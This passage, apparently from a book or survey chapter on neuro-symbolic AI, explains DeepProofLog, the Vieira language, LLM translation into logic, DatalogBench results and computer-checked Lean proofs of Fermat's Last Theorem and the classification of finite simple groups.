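In this test, Scallop kept the three most probable proofs of each fact. Those proofs remain readable, but Jiao and colleagues warn that leaving out the others can bias the result. EXAL samples possible explanations of each answer instead of counting them all, though it still has to instantiate the rules. A-NeSI trains another network to predict the result of the reasoning. This method is the least readable of the three, because a user can no longer trace a probability of 0.50 back to readings with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.02.

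DeepProofLog uses a network to choose the steps of a proof. At any point the prover has a goal, which is the list of statements it still has to prove. To prove that Italy is in Europe, for instance, it could apply a rule that a country lies on the same continent as its neighbour. The new goal is to find a neighbour of Italy and prove that the neighbour is in Europe. The network represents each goal as a vector and gives every possible next goal a probability:

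p(next goal | current goal) = exp(current · next) / (sum of exp(current · g) over all possible next goals g)

The dot stands for the dot product of two vectors, which is large when they point in similar directions. As in DeepStochLog, the probability of a proof is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the probability of a query is the sum of the probabilities of its successful proofs.

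Jiao and colleagues treat proving as a game. The prover gets +1 for completing a proof of a true statement and −1 for a false one. False statements can have proofs because rules such as the one about neighbours have exceptions. The prover can also give up at any step, so it can learn to abandon proofs of false statements.

If there are few distinct goals, DeepProofLog can add up all the proofs exactly. It does addition column by column, as in the example of 63, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of digits. It got 37.8% of sums right on 100-digit numbers. This is better than it seems, because each sum depends on 200 images, and a classifier that reads 99.07% of single digits correctly would get only 15.4% right. The exact version also finished training on 500-digit numbers and got 6.0% of sums right, but this figure is very uncertain because the 10,000 standard test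 images make only ten sums of that length.

The sampled version, which is for problems with too many goals to list, tries individual proofs and learns from the results. On sums of 100-digit numbers, it finished training but got every answer wrong.

DeepProofLog's probabilities also differ from DeepProbLog's in that they describe the prover's behaviour rather than uncertainty about the world. A probability of 0.7 for a step means that the prover takes that step 70% of the time, not that a fact has a 70% chance of being true.

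Jiao and colleagues call DeepProofLog's decisions on knowledge bases fully interpretable because each comes with a proof. The proofs are stricter than those of a neural theorem prover, since every step applies a rule exactly. But a proof does not show why the network preferred one step to another. The final score also builds on the output of RotatE, a method that compares vectors and gives no proofs. On WN18RR, which contains facts about word meanings, RotatE alone had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.833 and DeepProofLog raised it to 0.834, so the proofs explain almost none of the accuracy there. They contributed more on a data set of family relations, where the score rose from 0.968 to 0.986.

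### The work of writing rules and choosing concepts

Many remedies for slow inference also need human effort, since Jiao and colleagues describe many of them as tailored to one task and laborious to adapt to another. Their own exact version is fast at addition because a programmer wrote the program to add column by column, with a carry. A rule that treated each number as a whole would express the same arithmetic without this shortcut.

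Designers also have to decide in advance what the network will recognise. Fenske and colleagues compare the declaration of a neural symbol to a contract, because it fixes the types of input and output that the rest of the system can rely on. If designers leave out a concept such as ink colour, adding it later takes more training and perhaps more labelled examples.

Rules are difficult to write even when the concepts are clear. In Datalog, the language on which Scallop builds, a programmer has to think at once about recursion (defining a relation through itself), how facts combine, and negation (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026, *DatalogBench*). Software can search for suitable rules, but it usually needs tables of facts that the program should and should not derive. On the tasks where help would be useful, producing those tables is most of the work.

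### Foundation models inside a logic program

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models* that problems with scaling and training have limited trained neuro-symbolic systems to simplistic tasks. A program can avoid this training by applying rules to the outputs of an existing foundation model, which is a large network trained on a broad collection of data.

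Vieira, a language presented by Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Relational Programming with Foundation Models*, does this by treating each model as a relation. Suppose a program compares mountains, in the Prolog notation used so far:

```
higher(A, B) :- height(A, M), height(B, N), M > N.
```

A language model can supply the values for `height`. The program sends it the name of a mountain, receives a number and stores the name and number as a fact. The rule then compares the numbers exactly, so the model does not have to compare them. A user can see both heights and correct a wrong one.

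Li, Huang and colleagues built Vieira by extending the compiler for Scallop. They connected 12 models to it, including GPT for text, CLIP for matching images with descriptions, and SAM for outlining objects in images. On nine tasks involving language, images and databases, Vieira programs were at least as accurate as competitive alternatives.

However, the models are still functions that need an input. The query `height(mont_blanc, M)` works because it names the mountain, but `height(X, 4808)` has no input to send to the model. The program would need a list of mountains to try or a second prompt for the reverse question, and the two prompts may give inconsistent answers because of the reversal curse.

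A pretrained model does not learn its concepts from the program's final answers, so it avoids the reasoning shortcuts that such training can cause. But its concepts can still be wrong. If it confuses two mountains with similar names, the rule will compare the wrong heights without any sign of a problem.

### Language models that write the logic

A language model can also translate a whole problem into logic and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules. The solver's conclusions follow from the formulas it receives, but the formulas may not match the text. Suppose a notice states that only members may enter, and the model writes

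```
may_enter(X) :- member(X).
```

This rule allows every member to enter, whereas the notice only bars non-members. If Ann is a member whom the club has suspended, the solver will use valid reasoning to derive the wrong answer, that she may enter.

Translation into logic works well when the text already resembles logic. *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025) tested GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 with symbolic solvers. Translation was accurate on ProntoQA and ProofWriter, whose problems are generated from clear logical templates, but much less accurate on FOLIO and AR-LSAT, whose problems were written or selected by hand and often leave the logic implicit. Translation errors caused a large share of the reasoning failures on those last two sets. *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier findings that even the most advanced models make systematic errors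 when translating a single sentence.

Researchers have tried several fixes. One is to have the model list its predicates first and then write the formulas, so that a small checking model can catch a predicate with the wrong number of arguments. *Adaptive Selection of Symbolic Languages for Improving LLM Logical Reasoning* (2025) describes three others: splitting long sentences into simpler ones, returning the solver's error messages to the model, and translating the formulas into English and back into logic to see whether they change. The last method would miss the mistake about members if the model also mistranslated its formula back into English as "only members may enter".

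*DatalogBench* gives the most precise recent figures. Each of its 136 tasks gives a language model a question in plain English and the names and types of the relations involved. The model has to write a program, which counts as correct only if it produces exactly the right facts on every hidden test.

| Who wrote the programs | Correct programs |
|---|---|
| search software that learns from examples | at most 36.0% |
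| six language models, average without an example | 52.9% |
| best language model, with one example | 75.7% |
| Codex, a coding agent, with GPT 5.6 Sol | 83.1% |
| Claude Code, a coding agent, with Claude Opus 5 | 86.8% |

When Li, Jiang and colleagues prompted the models directly, 27.2% of the programs did not compile, most often because the model used a new predicate without declaring it properly. Another 14.8% ran but derived the wrong facts. Because the agents could run their programs and read the error messages, they avoided almost all compilation failures. The number of programs per run that compiled but were incorrect fell less, from 29 to 17 with Claude Code and from 29 to 23 with Codex.

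Most of the remaining errors involved recursion. The animal program shows how such an error can go unnoticed. Suppose a model wrote its second rule as

```
is_bigger(X, Y) :- bigger(X, Z), bigger(Z, Y).
```

The rule correctly derives that an elephant is bigger than a donkey. But it only covers chains of two facts, so the program misses that an elephant is bigger than a monkey and finds only seven of the nine pairs. Someone who tested only the elephant and donkey pair would accept it. The agents could test their programs on one set of facts with known answers, and 11% to 13% of the programs that passed this test failed the hidden ones.

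A written program is still easier to inspect and correct than an answer that comes straight from a language model. A Datalog expert can find the missing recursion by reading one line, and can fix it without retraining anything. This requires the program to be short enough to read. The reference programs in *DatalogBench* have 5.1 rules on average, but the longest has 57.

### Computer-checked mathematics

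In mathematics, AI systems now write formal proofs far too long for anyone to read, and software checks them. Lean is a language for writing definitions, statements and proofs, and its core program, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results.

In August 2026, dozens of agents based on Anthropic's model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the work took 11 days and about six billion tokens (the units of text a model produces). The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally set priorities, but Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the only Lean code they wrote was the one-line statement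 of the theorem.

Two months later, a team at the company Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents for 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, states that the kernel checked every logical step. The work also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, but the team had to resolve 34 noteworthy differences from the published record.

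We can trust these theorems without understanding the networks. The agents made mistakes, and one Claude agent abandoned its planned argument after another pointed out a false claim in it. Such mistakes slow the work but cannot make the final theorem false, because Lean's kernel rejects any step that does not follow. Like a hard-constraint layer, Lean restricts which outputs get through but does not show how the network produced them.

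The symbolic form also doesn't make the proofs easy to understand. At one line per second, reading nonstop, a person would need 150 days to read the proof of Fermat's theorem and 499 days to read the classification. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can follow. The code is also hard to reuse, since most of it is machine-written and not yet in a form that Mathlib, the main community library for Lean, would accept. A later project, Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, is meant for reuse. It presents a 16-million-line version of a standard reference on algebraic geometry, and people and agents can import its definitions and theorems into new proofs.

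The guarantee depends on the statement, the axioms and the checker. Fermat's theorem is easy to state, and a separate tool confirmed that the statement matches the one in Mathlib. The classification of finite simple groups is harder to state correctly because it refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional ones. If a definition were wrong, Lean could correctly verify a different theorem from the intended one.

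The checker can have faults too. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a short, meaningless proof that Lean accepted. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text, starting from a given position. When that position was extremely distant, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Together the two results implied that an empty text is not empty, and any statement follows from a contradiction.

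The false proof relied on an extra axiom that makes Lean trust compiled code, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this axiom when a user checks what a proof depends on. Anthropic's proof uses only the three standard axioms, and two independent external checkers examined it. Lean's developers finished correcting the function within five days, but Trail of Bits recommends more alternative checkers so that a fault in one program cannot validate a false proof.

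### Which tasks have a checker?

A program can check an answer if people can state all the requirements in symbols, but it cannot check how those symbols relate to the world or to what someone meant.

| Task | What a program can check | What remains unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| formal proof | every step from the axioms to the theorem | whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Sudoku from a photograph | whether the solution obeys the rules | whether the network read the printed digits correctly |
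| Datalog program from a question | whether it compiles and passes the available tests | its results on other inputs |
| logic problem in English | whether the answer follows from the formulas | whether the formulas match the text |
| stopping a car | whether the decision follows from the predicted concepts | whether there is a pedestrian on the road |

Mathematics suits this arrangement because a formal theorem is already symbolic. Researchers designed neural predicates for perception tasks, which don't suit it because no formula defines, for example, what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. A program that checked the `pedestrian` output would therefore need a second network, which could also be wrong.
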